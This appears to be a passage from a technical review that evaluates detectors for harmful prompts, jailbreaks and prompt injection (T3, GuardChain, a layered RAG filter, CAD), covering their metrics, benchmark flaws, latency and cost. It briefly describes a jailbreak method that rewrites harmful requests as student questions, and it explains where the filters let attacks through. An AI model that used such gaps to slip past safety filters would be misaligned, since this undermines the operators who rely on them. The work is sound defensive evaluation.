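A fair comparison sets the combined filter and the single check to the same false-alarm rate. Adding a check usually makes a filter flag more texts, both good and bad, and an operator could get a similar effect by lowering the single check's threshold. AUROC and FPR@95 avoid this problem because AUROC covers all thresholds and FPR@95 fixes one of the two error rates for both filters. F1 has the problem if each filter keeps its own threshold.

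### One score at every layer

Checks on embeddings usually use the last layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computed three scores at every layer of a model fine-tuned to classify SST-2 film-review sentences: Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity to the closest training text, and a depth score that measures how centrally a text lies among the training texts. The last layer rarely gave the highest AUROC, and the best layer varied across the unfamiliar datasets.

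The proposed remedy is to use all the layers. For a model with 12 layers and the publisher's four news topics, a class-based score gives 48 numbers per text, one for each layer and topic. The method combines the 12 numbers for each topic, then takes the smallest of the four results, since a familiar text needs to be close to only one topic. The simplest way to combine the 12 numbers is to take their average, median or minimum. A more elaborate way is to treat them as a small embedding and fit an anomaly detector to the embeddings of the training texts. Neither way requires examples of unfamiliar text.

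An anomaly detector can find patterns that an average hides. Suppose two layers give scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar texts, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. A text that scores 1.5 at one layer and −1.5 at the other has an average of 0, which looks ordinary. Its Mahalanobis distance from the familiar pairs is 6.7, because the two scores almost never differ this much. A text that scores 1.5 at both layers has a distance of only 1.5, and so does a text that scores −1.5 at both, although both of its scores indicate an unusually normal text.

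The study compared these methods on a new benchmark, MILTOOD-C, with four models, more than 186 pairs of datasets, four languages and up to 150 classes. Combining the layers worked about as well as an oracle that uses the test results to pick the best layer, which is a good result for a method that never sees unfamiliar text. This also suggests that the combined layers detect little that the best single layer would miss, so the main benefit is that the operator doesn't have to guess which layer is best. The paper notes that two earlier image studies found no significant gain from combining layers, so the benefit may be specific to text.

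### Several scores from one model

The benchmark by Baran and colleagues includes a small test of this design. ViM, which combines the embedding with the logits, had a higher AUROC than energy, which uses only the logits, on four kinds of input: other headline categories, new topics, new sources and nonsense headlines. The nearest-neighbour check, which uses only the embedding, beat ViM on three of the four and missed far fewer whole film reviews. At least on that classifier, adding the logits to the embedding did not reliably improve on a good score that used the embedding alone.

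### Four features from each of three encoders

T3, by Ganguly and colleagues, filters prompts to a language model and learns only from safe prompts. For each new prompt, it combines twelve features, four from each of three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2).

The features depend on neighbourhoods within two collections of texts, the stored safe prompts and the new prompts under test. A text's neighbourhood is a ball around its embedding whose radius is the distance to the *k*-th nearest text in the same collection.

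| Feature | Value for a new prompt | Depends on other new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies in the neighbourhood of at least one safe prompt, otherwise 0 | no |
| Density | the number of safe prompts whose neighbourhoods contain it, divided by *k* times the number of safe prompts | no |
| Coverage | 1 if its own neighbourhood contains at least one safe prompt, otherwise 0 | yes |
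| Recall | the share of safe prompts that lie in its own neighbourhood | yes |

"Precision" and "recall" are unfortunate names here, since these features have nothing to do with a filter's precision or detection rate.

Another model then learns which combinations of the twelve numbers are typical of safe prompts. T3-GMM fits a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to these combinations, while T3-OCSVM draws a boundary around most of them. Both treat unusual combinations as suspicious.

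The headline result is an FPR@95 of 2.0% for T3-OCSVM on OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a safety classifier that the paper calls the best baseline. Three competitors did better than DuoGuard on the same data: Perspective API, a commercial toxicity-scoring service (51.7%), the safety classifier PolyGuard (53.2%), and one version of LlamaGuard (70.0%). The table compares T3-OCSVM with the strongest competitor on each of six datasets and with a nearest-neighbour check on a single encoder.

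| Harmful texts | Nearest neighbour | Best competitor | T3-OCSVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 90.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) | 2.0% |
| Davidson | 94.3% | 10.7% (Perspective API) | 3.5% |
| HatEval | 80.6% | 25.9% (PolyGuard) | 4.1% |
| HASOC | 82.4% | 40.6% (Perspective API) | 18.6% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 83.0% | 51.1% (Perspective API) | 16.7% |
| CivilComments | 87.9% | 14.1% (Perspective API) | 17.2% |

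T3 led by a wide margin on most of these datasets and lost narrowly on CivilComments. The other single scores did no better than the nearest-neighbour check. On OffensEval, the energy score had an FPR@95 of 93.6% and Mahalanobis distance had one of 96.5%. Across the six datasets, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.623 and 0.726, far below the 0.944 in the paper's illustration with 2,000 toxic texts.

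The 2.0% on OffensEval most likely means that 2.0% of the offensive texts got through at a threshold that flagged 5% of safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 the other way round, as the share of safe prompts that a filter flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but their printed percentages match fractions of the harmful prompts. AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, has 520 prompts, and the values for the two versions of T3, 15.77% and 17.31%, are 82/520 and 90/520. Another test used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. Its result of 4.35% is 2/46, and no whole number out of 250 gives that figure.

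On this reading, the comparison is fair for this section's purposes because every filter flags 5% of the same safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues' main claim is that T3 cuts false positives by a factor of up to 40, but with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5% for all filters, T3 would instead reduce the number of missed texts.

FPR@95 puts filters that return only a label at a disadvantage. For LlamaGuard, the researchers converted "safe" to a score of 0.9 and "unsafe" to 0.1 or less, which leaves almost no choice of threshold. With this conversion, the 1-billion-parameter version had an FPR@95 of 100% on OffensEval, compared with 70.0% when they used its probability for "safe" instead.

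### Where T3's advantage comes from

T3 uses more features and more encoders than the nearest-neighbour check, and it also uses information about the other prompts under test. The paper's ablation, in which the researchers removed features and measured again, separates the effect of that information from the effects of the other two differences. The ranges cover four datasets.

| Features | AUROC | FPR@95 |
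|---|---|---|
| Precision and density only | 0.949–0.967 | 20.8–34.9% |
| Recall and coverage only | 0.985–0.999 | 0.1–3.9% |
| All four | 0.997–1.000 | 0.1–1.6% |

Recall and coverage, the two features that depend on other new prompts, account for nearly all of the performance. The ablation setup must also have been easier than that of the main tests, because on RealToxicityPrompts, which appears in both, the full version of T3 had an FPR@95 of 16.7% in the main test but at most 1.6% in the ablation. An operator who can use only precision and density should therefore expect results worse than 21–35% on data like that of the main test.

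A filter that receives prompts one at a time cannot compute recall or coverage as defined, because a lone prompt has no neighbours among the new prompts. In a batch, the values depend on which other prompts are present. Suppose embeddings lie on a line, with stored safe prompts at 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 100, and new safe prompts at 0.5, 1.5, and so on up to 99.5. With *k* = 1, a single harmful prompt at 110 has its nearest new neighbour at 99.5, so its neighbourhood contains the stored prompt at 100 and its coverage is 1, the same as for a safe prompt. If the batch instead contains ten harmful prompts between 110 and 111, each has a close harmful neighbour, so its neighbourhood contains no safe prompt and its coverage is 0.

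These features are thus best at detecting harmful prompts that arrive in groups. A benchmark that tests thousands of harmful prompts together provides such groups, but live traffic often will not. If 1% of prompts are harmful and the filter processes 32 at a time, a harmful prompt is the only one in its batch 73% of the time. The definitions also don't specify whether safe and harmful test prompts share a batch. If they were batched separately, every harmful prompt would have only harmful neighbours, which no live filter could arrange. Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on batches of 32 prompts, but in those runs they measured its speed and not its detection.

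An operator could make recall and coverage computable for single prompts by comparing each prompt with a stored window of recent traffic, though a rare attack would still look much like the single harmful prompt in the example. The paper's proofs do not establish whether this would work, because they concern average feature values as both collections grow without limit. For instance, with *k* = 1 and equally large collections, a safe prompt among other safe prompts has a coverage of 1 with probability 1/2. In a batch of harmful prompts, where these are twice as dense as the stored safe ones, the probability is 1/3. This difference would be easy to detect across thousands of prompts, but the coverage of one prompt is very weak evidence of it.

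No experiment in the paper compares three encoders with one while leaving everything else unchanged. The closest is a test with larger embedding models, in which T3-OCSVM's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model and to 39.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. It is unclear from the paper whether the larger model replaced all three encoders or only one. If it replaced all three, part of the increase may come from using a single encoder. T3 still did much better than the other scores on the same embeddings, all of which had an FPR@95 above 93%. However, the increase contradicts the paper's conclusion that the choice of encoder hardly matters.

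In another experiment, the researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, write a safety analysis of each prompt, then computed embeddings of the analysis followed by the prompt. On OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that language models often refuse without good reason, FPR@95 got worse, rising from 25.2% to 41.0% for T3-OCSVM and from 22.2% to 32.7% for T3-GMM. The researchers explain that the analysis pulled borderline but harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. On toxic prompts in other languages, however, the analysis improved T3-GMM, for example raising its AUROC in Spanish from 0.952 to 0.982.

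### Harmful texts from a different genre

The safe prompts in T3's main tests are instructions and questions to an assistant, from the datasets Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Many of the harmful texts are tweets and online comments. A filter that only learned to tell an instruction from a tweet would do well in these tests without recognising harm. The tests include no harmless tweets, which such a filter would wrongly flag.

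Results are much weaker on harmful instructions, which are closer in genre to the safe prompts. On HarmBench, T3-OCSVM accepted 58.5% of the harmful prompts at the 5% threshold, while LlamaGuard, scored by its probability, accepted 36.0%. T3-OCSVM accepted 68.0% of the prompts in MaliciousInstruct and 87.6% of those in XSTest, where its AUROC was 0.580, but only 17.3% of those in AdvBench. The single scores did even worse on most of these sets. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.272 on AdvBench and 0.229 on XSTest, so it usually rated the harmful instructions as more normal than the safe prompts.

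That reversal may explain part of T3's success on AdvBench. A distance check flags only prompts that are too far from the safe ones, but T3 flags any unusual combination of features, including one caused by being too close. Prompts in a benchmark also tend to resemble one another, which affects recall and coverage.

OR-Bench is a better-matched test because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same collection. After training on 3,500 of the safe prompts, T3-GMM missed 22.2% of 600 toxic ones, while LlamaGuard missed 14.8% and DuoGuard 43.5%. Training on the benchmark's own safe prompts gave T3 an advantage, but an operator can do the same with its own traffic. The OCSVM version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. On OR-Bench, then, T3 detects something beyond genre, but its lead over trained safety classifiers largely disappears.

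The claims about other languages and subjects have the same weakness. T3-OCSVM had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, and according to Ganguly and colleagues, it was trained only on English. If so, the comparison contains no harmless prompts in the other 13 languages, and a filter that flagged all Polish text would score just as well on Polish. T3 also had an AUROC of 0.995 on harmful programming requests, but the comparison was with general instructions, so the result does not show whether T3 would flag harmless requests for code.

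T3 missed only 2 of 46 prompts produced by HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as questions from a curious student. This is encouraging, but the test included no harmless student questions, so T3 may have flagged the prompts for their style. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers from an assistant, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. Even the preferred answers contain a lot of toxic text, and the two answers in a pair can differ by a single word. According to the paper's appendix, HH-RLHF was also one of the sources of "safe" training data in the main tests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that T3 trains on safe text alone.

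On WildGuardMix, T3-OCSVM had an FPR@95 of 36.6%, compared with 76.9% for PolyGuard. The researchers counted a prompt as harmful in this test if it had a harmful label or an adversarial style. This labeling would penalize a safety classifier for correctly accepting a harmless prompt in an adversarial style.

### A cascade from word patterns to a neural network

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, test GuardChain, a cascade that screens prompts for jailbreaks in three stages. The first stage is a list of patterns. The second is LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, applied to TF-IDF features. The third is Mamba-130M, a neural network with about 130 million parameters. The cascade blocks a prompt if its LightGBM score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is above 0.65, allows it if the score is below 0.35, and otherwise sends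 it to Mamba. The cascade is meant to save computation, so a small loss of detection could be acceptable.

The data come from nine public sources with 43,523 different prompts, 55% of them malicious. In the first test, all sources contribute to both training and test data. The second test alters the same prompts with character substitutions such as "3" for "e", typing errors and invisible characters. The third uses four sources for training and the other five for testing. The table gives F1 scores.

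| Filter | Mixed sources | Altered prompts | Held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.412 |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.942 | 0.435 |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.573 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.981 |

The full cascade did not beat the better of LightGBM and Mamba in any of the three tests. However, each filter has its own false-alarm rate, so F1 alone is not enough to tell which design is better.

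On mixed sources, the loss probably comes from the list of patterns. It decides 17.7% of the prompts before they reach LightGBM, and no later stage can reverse a wrong block. Majhi and colleagues do not report how many of these decisions were wrong, but the F1 values allow an estimate. LightGBM alone caught 3,037 of 3,168 malicious prompts and flagged 68 of 2,756 benign ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. If the patterns only block prompts and LightGBM's other decisions stay the same, an F1 of 0.909 requires at least 470 false alarms, or 17% of benign prompts. Adding Mamba recovered almost none of the loss, which is consistent with most errors happening in the first stage. On altered prompts, the patterns matched much less often and the loss was much smaller.

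The test on held-out sources has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 benign ones, so a filter that flags everything would score an F1 of 0.985. The false-alarm rates are more informative than F1 here. Mamba's precision of 0.987 and detection rate of 0.975 imply about 3,116 correct alarms and 41 false ones. Majhi and colleagues report that it classified 58% of the benign prompts correctly, which means 42 false alarms.

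| Filter | Detection rate | False alarms among 100 benign prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 26.0% | 3 | 0.412 |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 27.8% | 3 | 0.435 |
| All three stages | 40.2% | 7 | 0.573 |
| Mamba alone | 97.5% | 42 | 0.981 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100 | 0.985 |

The gap between 0.573 and 0.981 therefore compares a filter that flags 7% of benign prompts with one that flags 42%. If 1% of traffic were malicious, about 5% of the cascade's alarms and 2% of Mamba's would be correct, so neither would be very useful for automatic blocking. A fair comparison would raise Mamba's threshold until it also flagged 7 benign prompts, but the paper does not report one. With so few benign prompts, the 42% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

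Mamba may also have had an unfair advantage. Majhi and colleagues use one trained version of it for all three tests and never state that its training excluded the five held-out sources. The training data for the mixed test contain about 70% of the prompts from every source, which would include most of the prompts in the held-out test. Gemma-2B, a larger language model, had an F1 of 0.795 on the held-out test after training on the four permitted sources and 0.997 after training on the mixed data. In an appendix, LightGBM reaches 0.991 on the held-out test in an experiment that appears to use the mixed training data, compared with 0.412 in the main results. Mamba's 0.981 is much closer to the scores of models that had seen the held-out sources.

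The cascade also has a weakness that does not depend on this question. LightGBM gives many unfamiliar attacks a confidently low score, so they never reach Mamba, and improving Mamba would not help catch them. Majhi and colleagues put the share of such attacks at 72.2%, but this counts all 2,307 attacks that the first two stages missed. Mamba later caught 397 of these, so those must have reached it. At most, the remaining 1,910 attacks, or 59.8% of the total, escaped in this way.

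### Sending more prompts to the second check

An appendix of the same paper reports a more favourable result for combining checks. Majhi and colleagues varied how close to 0.5 the first score had to be before the cascade passed the prompt to Mamba, and tested each setting on altered prompts. The first check was either LightGBM or a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier on TF-IDF features. The detection and false-alarm rates below follow from the reported precision and F1, assuming the same 3,168 malicious and 2,756 benign prompts as before.

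| First check | Distance from 0.5 that counts as undecided | Sent to Mamba | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | up to 0.05 | 3.6% | 21% | 3.0% |
| LightGBM | up to 0.35 | 34.4% | 49% | 4.1% |
| SVM | up to 0.05 | 6.1% | 34% | 5.6% |
| SVM | up to 0.35 | 54.6% | 74% | 6.1% |
| None (Mamba alone) | | 100% | 94% | 10.3% |

For the SVM, sending more prompts to Mamba raised the detection rate by 40 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by only half a point. Because the two settings have nearly the same false-alarm rate, the higher detection rate is good evidence that the second check helped.

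On altered prompts, the first checks in this experiment do far worse than LightGBM does in the main results, probably because they were trained only on clean prompts. Mamba was trained on altered prompts, so it could recognise attacks that the first check could not have learned. Adding Mamba would help much less if the first check had the same training. In the main results, LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.948 on altered prompts, and adding the other two stages lowered it slightly.

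Majhi and colleagues argue that LightGBM-type checks and Mamba complement each other because only 23% of their errors overlap. They measured this with an SVM and Mamba on the mixed sources, where each was wrong on about 4% of prompts. If the errors were independent, both checks would be wrong on about 2% of the prompts that either check got wrong. The two checks therefore fail together more often than independent checks would, although most errors are still made by only one of them.

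To exploit the difference, a filter needs a way to choose between the two checks for each prompt. The researchers trained a small router that uses the LightGBM score and simple properties such as length and repetition to decide whether to send the prompt on to Mamba. On mixed sources, the router raised F1 from 0.970 to 0.980 while sending on only 1.1% of prompts, or about 65. The gain in F1 corresponds to about 60 fewer errors, so nearly every prompt sent on must have been a mistake that Mamba then corrected. Such accuracy would be remarkable and should be tested on other data. On altered prompts, the router had an F1 of 0.314, compared with 0.346 for LightGBM alone, because what it had learned about LightGBM's reliability on clean text did not carry over.

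### When a second check is worth adding

A second check should be compared with a lower threshold on the first. Both produce extra alarms, and the better option catches more bad inputs for the same number of additional false alarms. On GuardChain's held-out sources, adding Mamba to the first two stages caught another 12.4% of attacks and flagged another 4% of benign prompts. If 1% of traffic were malicious, about 3% of these extra alarms would be correct. Adding Mamba was worthwhile only if lowering LightGBM's threshold until it flagged another 4% of benign prompts would have caught less than another 12.4% of attacks, and the published results do not show whether that is the case.

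A second check helps most when it has information that the first one lacks. In the experiment with altered prompts, the second check had been trained on the alterations. In T3, it used the position of other prompts in the batch, which helps only if a live filter can also access that information. Another score from the same embedding adds less, and combining layers mainly protects the operator from choosing a bad layer.

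A second check also helps only if the first leaves room for improvement. When Ganguly and colleagues treated mathematics problems as familiar and texts on philosophy, literature or cooking as unfamiliar, nearly all methods, including single scores, separated them almost perfectly. A publisher worried only about recipes and poems may need just one good distance check. But detecting gardening columns in the house style and threats in plain English requires different kinds of evidence. The publisher could use a distance score on a fine-tuned embedding to detect the columns and a safety classifier to detect the threats, with thresholds that keep their combined false alarms within its limit.

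The cascade also requires the first check to be uncertain when it is wrong. An operator can test this by sending a random sample of confidently accepted texts to the second check. If the second check flags many of them and an editor agrees, the undecided band is too narrow or the first check is unsuitable for the traffic. The sample also shows how many of the extra alarms are correct on the operator's own texts, which a benchmark with 100 benign prompts cannot do.

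## Measurements of latency, running cost and training cost

Each check an operator adds increases the delay and computation for every text, and usually requires data and training before the filter can start. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers time different operations on different machines.

### What a latency figure has to state

Latency is the time between an input's arrival and the filter's decision. It depends heavily on hardware. Majhi and colleagues found that Mamba-130M, the neural network in GuardChain's last stage, took 24.3 ms per prompt on an A100 data-centre GPU and 1,696 ms without a GPU, partly because the software then fell back on a version that processes text sequentially.

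Batch size matters because a GPU can process many texts together in much less time than it would take to process them one at a time. Suppose one text takes 20 ms and a batch of 32 takes 64 ms. The computation time per text falls to 2 ms, but each text waits 64 ms plus any time spent waiting for the batch to fill. Reporting only the 2 ms figure would therefore understate latency.

Latency also depends on the texts being tested. LightGBM, GuardChain's usual second stage, took 49.4 ms on ordinary prompts and 65.7 ms on altered versions of the same prompts. Majhi and colleagues used the same latency figure for Mamba in every test, so their results don't show whether it also slows down on altered prompts. A latency figure should come with the length of the test texts, preferably in tokens.

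The first few requests after startup are often slow because the software is still loading the model and reserving memory. Testers normally discard these warm-up requests and should state that they did. On a GPU, testers also have to wait for the result before stopping the timer, because a program can send work to the GPU and continue running before the GPU has finished.

Majhi and colleagues report only mean latencies, which can hide a minority of slow requests. If 90 out of 100 requests take 10 ms and the other ten take 200 ms, the mean is 29 ms. The median is 10 ms, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish, is 200 ms.

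Researchers also disagree about which steps to time. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) compares its checker for image classifiers with an earlier one, Dissector, whose developers had timed only its final analysis. Xiao et al. also timed the computation of the probabilities that this analysis needs as input, because a deployed checker has to do both. For text, the equivalent would be to leave out the time spent splitting the text into tokens.

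A reader also needs to know whether the latency figure includes the protected model. An extra 20 ms makes a 5 ms classifier five times slower but hardly matters for a language model that takes a second. With such a slow model, the operator can also run the check and the model at the same time, so the user waits only for the slower of the two. For a 20 ms check and a 1,000 ms model, this reduces the wait from 1,020 ms to 1,000 ms. However, the model also starts processing bad inputs, which is dangerous if it can do something irreversible, such as sending an email, before the check finishes.

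Most published latencies come from one request at a time, whereas requests to a live service may have to queue. If requests arrive at random, each takes a fixed time *t*, and the machine is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait in the queue is

ρ*t* / (2(1 − ρ)).

If a check takes 20.5 ms, a machine that receives 10 requests per second is busy 20.5% of the time, and requests wait an average of 2.6 ms for their check to start. At 40 requests per second, the machine is busy 82% of the time and the average wait is 47 ms, more than twice as long as the check.

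### Checks that reuse the classifier's internal state

Low confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance use numbers that the protected classifier already computes, so they add very little computation. In a classifier the size of BERT, with about 85 million weights in its layers, a text of 100 tokens requires about 8.5 billion multiplications, because the model uses each weight once per token. With embeddings of 768 numbers and four classes, the Mahalanobis score multiplies a 768 × 768 matrix by one vector per class, which takes 2.4 million multiplications, or 0.03% as many. Comparing the text with 100,000 stored embeddings takes 77 million, or 0.9%. Real overheads are somewhat larger (about 2% for Mahalanobis distance in the timings by Hofmann and colleagues) because moving data and starting each operation also take time.

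But such a check has to wait for some or all of the classifier to run, so it can save only the work that remains. If the filter rejects 1% of texts, a check halfway through the layers saves about 0.5% of the classifier's work, and a check on the last layer saves none. Any larger saving has to come from skipping later steps, such as a slow fallback model or review by an editor.

Reusing the internal state can also be slow. Xiao and colleagues reported that SelfChecker, their checker for image classifiers, added 34.98 ms on a machine with a desktop GPU. At each layer, SelfChecker estimates how densely the training images of each class lie around the new image's features, and picks the class with the highest density. It normally raises an alarm if at least half of a selected set of layers disagree with the classifier's answer. To estimate density, it places a bell-shaped curve on every training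 image and adds up the curves, which takes 640,000 terms per new image with 40,000 training images and 16 layers. Mahalanobis distance avoids this sum by replacing the training set with one mean per class and one matrix.

For tabular data, a checker can derive limits on each input feature from the trained weights in advance, so checking a new row takes only a few comparisons. Raw text has no fixed columns for such limits to apply to.

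### The arithmetic of a cascade

If the first check in a cascade takes *t*₁ and sends a share *s* of texts on to a second, which takes *t*₂, the average time is

*t*₁ + *s* × *t*₂.

Suppose a 3.4 ms check sends the 20% of texts it cannot decide to a 24.3 ms model. The average time is 3.4 + 0.2 × 24.3 = 8.3 ms, about a third of what the model would take alone. But the texts sent to the model now take 27.7 ms in total, so if the times are constant, the median falls from 24.3 to 3.4 ms while the 95th percentile rises to 27.7 ms. A cascade like this reduces computing costs but does not help an operator meet a promised maximum response time.

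The average falls only if *t*₁ is less than (1 − *s*) × *t*₂. In this example, the first check has to settle at least 14% of the texts without the second.

The two times are for GuardChain's SVM and Mamba, and 20% is a plausible share of prompts for the SVM to send on. At the usual margin, the SVM was undecided on fewer than 8% of ordinary prompts and 19.3% of altered ones. The widest margin caught far more attacks, but the SVM then sent on 54.6% of the altered prompts. It took 4.9 ms on those prompts, so the average time per prompt would be about 18 ms.

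The cascade that Majhi and colleagues timed uses LightGBM instead of the SVM. It was slower than Mamba alone in all three of their tests.

| Prompts | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | Full cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | 49.4 ms | 24.3 ms | 32.8 ms |
| Altered | 65.7 ms | 24.3 ms | 39.0 ms |
| Held-out sources | 49.4 ms | 24.3 ms | 42.8 ms |

LightGBM takes about twice as long as Mamba, so this cascade could be faster than Mamba only if the word patterns that run first classified more than half of the prompts without LightGBM. They classified 17.7% of prompts from mixed sources. Any cost saving must therefore come from running LightGBM on a cheaper machine.

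### GuardChain's prices

Majhi and colleagues calculate running cost from latency and the December 2025 rental prices of AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Their formula for a million requests multiplies the hourly price by the latency in milliseconds and divides by 3,600, which gives the price of a thousand requests. The divisor should be 3.6, because a million requests of *t* ms take 1,000*t* seconds, or *t*/3.6 hours. Recalculating from the rounded latencies shows that nearly all the published prices follow the correct formula.

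| Check | Price of machine per hour | Latency | Published price per million | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | $0.202 | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | $0.19 |
| LightGBM | $0.202 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | $1.006 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | $6.79 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | $1.006 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | $1.006 | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | $13.55 |

Only the SVM's price is wrong by more than a cent. Correcting it changes the headline comparisons. DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, costs about 40 times as much as the SVM instead of 45, and Gemma costs about 71 times as much instead of 80.

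Majhi and colleagues measured latency on more powerful machines than the ones they priced. They ran the SVM and LightGBM on a 32-core server but used the price of a machine with four virtual cores. They ran the neural networks on an A100 but used the price of a machine with a smaller GPU. They acknowledge that they ran nothing on AWS and call the prices proxy estimates. The checks would probably take longer on the cheaper machines, and the slowdown might differ between checks.

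The formula also assumes that a machine handles one request at a time. If a GPU could process eight prompts together in twice the time of one, Mamba's price would fall to a quarter, or $1.70, which is less than LightGBM's $2.77. LightGBM's price might also fall, because a processor with several cores can work on several prompts at once. Without timings of both under load, it is uncertain which is cheaper.

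Operators usually rent machines by the hour, so they pay for idle time too. A cascade of the SVM and Mamba therefore saves money only when it reduces the number of GPU machines needed. A million requests a day keep Mamba busy for 6.75 hours, but renting its GPU machine all day costs $24.14. The cascade also needs the SVM's machine, at $4.85 a day, which brings the total to $28.99. At ten million requests a day, Mamba alone needs three GPU machines, which cost $72.43. A cascade that passes 20% of requests to Mamba still needs only one machine of each kind, so it costs $28.99, or 60% less.

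Majhi and colleagues estimate that the measured cascade costs $3.58 per million requests on held-out sources, 1.9 times less than Mamba alone. This estimate also needs correcting, because it appears to include the cost of LightGBM for 79.7% of prompts and only the cost of Mamba for the other 20.3%, although those prompts went through LightGBM first. Including LightGBM for every prompt gives 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = $4.15. However, the first two stages averaged only 37.4 ms on these prompts instead of 49.4 ms, and at that speed the total would be $3.48. Under the formula's assumptions, the cascade is therefore between 1.6 and 2 times cheaper than Mamba, but it misses far more attacks.

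### A layered filter timed step by step

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports the 95th-percentile latency of each step of a filter that protects chatbots that look up documents before answering. The filter checks the user's message, then the retrieved documents, then the answer. The measurements come from harmless queries sent one at a time to a machine with an A100 GPU, and they exclude the time the language model takes.

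| Step | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Match the message against known attack phrases | 2.1 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Classify the message with a small neural network | 18.4 ms | 27.6 ms |
| Scan the retrieved documents | 9.7 ms | 16.2 ms |
| Assemble the prompt with source labels | 1.8 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Apply rules to the answer | 11.3 ms | 19.8 ms |
| Compare the answer with the expected style | 17.9 ms | 26.4 ms |
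| Total | 61.2 ms | 97.4 ms |

Only the first two steps screen the user's message, and together they take 20.5 ms. Ahmed and colleagues put the language model's time at 300 to 2,000 ms, so screening the message adds 1% to 7% to that time, and the full system adds 3% to 20%.

Both totals equal the sums of the rows above them, so Ahmed and colleagues probably added the values up instead of timing complete requests. Adding 95th percentiles can overstate the total, because a request that is slow at one step is not necessarily slow at the others. If the steps varied independently and roughly followed normal distributions, the 95th percentile of the total would be about 78 ms, not 97.4 ms. However, Ahmed and colleagues warn that the true value could be higher than 97.4 ms in a busy service, because two of the steps share a neural network and requests may have to queue for it.

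The 11.3 ms for the rules on the answer is surprisingly low. One of the rules uses Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters. Majhi and colleagues measured 41.3 ms for a version of Llama Guard with only 1 billion parameters, also on an A100. The 11.3 ms may therefore leave out the largest model in the system. That omission would not affect the 20.5 ms for the message.

### Runs that get faster with a filter

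Another approach is to time the whole task with and without a defence. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports such timings for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The paper's own check, CAD, scans the text that a tool returns and deletes sentences that look like an attacker's instructions. The table shows the average running time relative to an undefended agent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn, and its last two columns help to interpret the times.

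| Defence | Time, AgentDojo | Time, AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65.8% | 59.6% |
| Segment | 0.70 | 0.97 | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| Spotlighting | 0.76 | 1.05 | 58.9% | 52.6% |
| Sandwich | 0.91 | 2.07 | 59.4% | 44.3% |
| CAD | 0.91 | 1.05 | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 62.6% | 56.1% |
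| ProtectAI | 1.60 | 1.69 | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| DataFilter | 2.25 | 3.20 | 64.2% | 12.8% |

Four defences have a ratio below 1 on AgentDojo. Checks can only add time, so either the agents did less work or the language model happened to respond faster during those runs.

The agents may have given up sooner, since all four defences lowered the share of completed tasks and an abandoned task can be short. But completing fewer tasks does not always shorten runs, as ProtectAI lowered the share much more and still made runs 60% longer. On AgentDyn, when there was no attack, agents with ProtectAI completed none of the tasks, yet the runs took 1.69 times as long, perhaps because an agent that loses the data it needs keeps requesting it.

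An agent also saves time if it doesn't carry out the attacker's instructions. If the timed runs included attacks, CAD could have saved time this way, because it stopped every attack in this test. Segment and Spotlighting stopped few attacks, so this can't explain much of their results.

The remaining possible explanation is variation in the language model's response time, which the published ratios can't separate from changes in the agent's behaviour. Spotlighting gives a sense of how large these effects are. It only changes how the prompt presents untrusted text and runs no model of its own, so nearly all of its 24% reduction must come from the agent or the language model. Because these effects can be that large, CAD's ratios of 0.91 and 1.05 are weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that CAD adds essentially no overhead.

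There is reason to measure CAD separately, because its work roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. For each sentence, CAD computes one embedding of the sentence alone and another of the user's request with the rest of the tool's text. It compares the second with an embedding of the complete text. A page of *n* sentences therefore needs 2*n* + 1 encoder runs. At 25 tokens per sentence, a page of 40 sentences has 1,000 tokens, but the encoder processes about 41,000, not counting the user's request. For 80 sentences, it processes about 162,000. This growth could go unnoticed on short pages and become a problem on long ones. Timing the check alone at several text lengths, and counting the agent's steps, would show how much time it adds.

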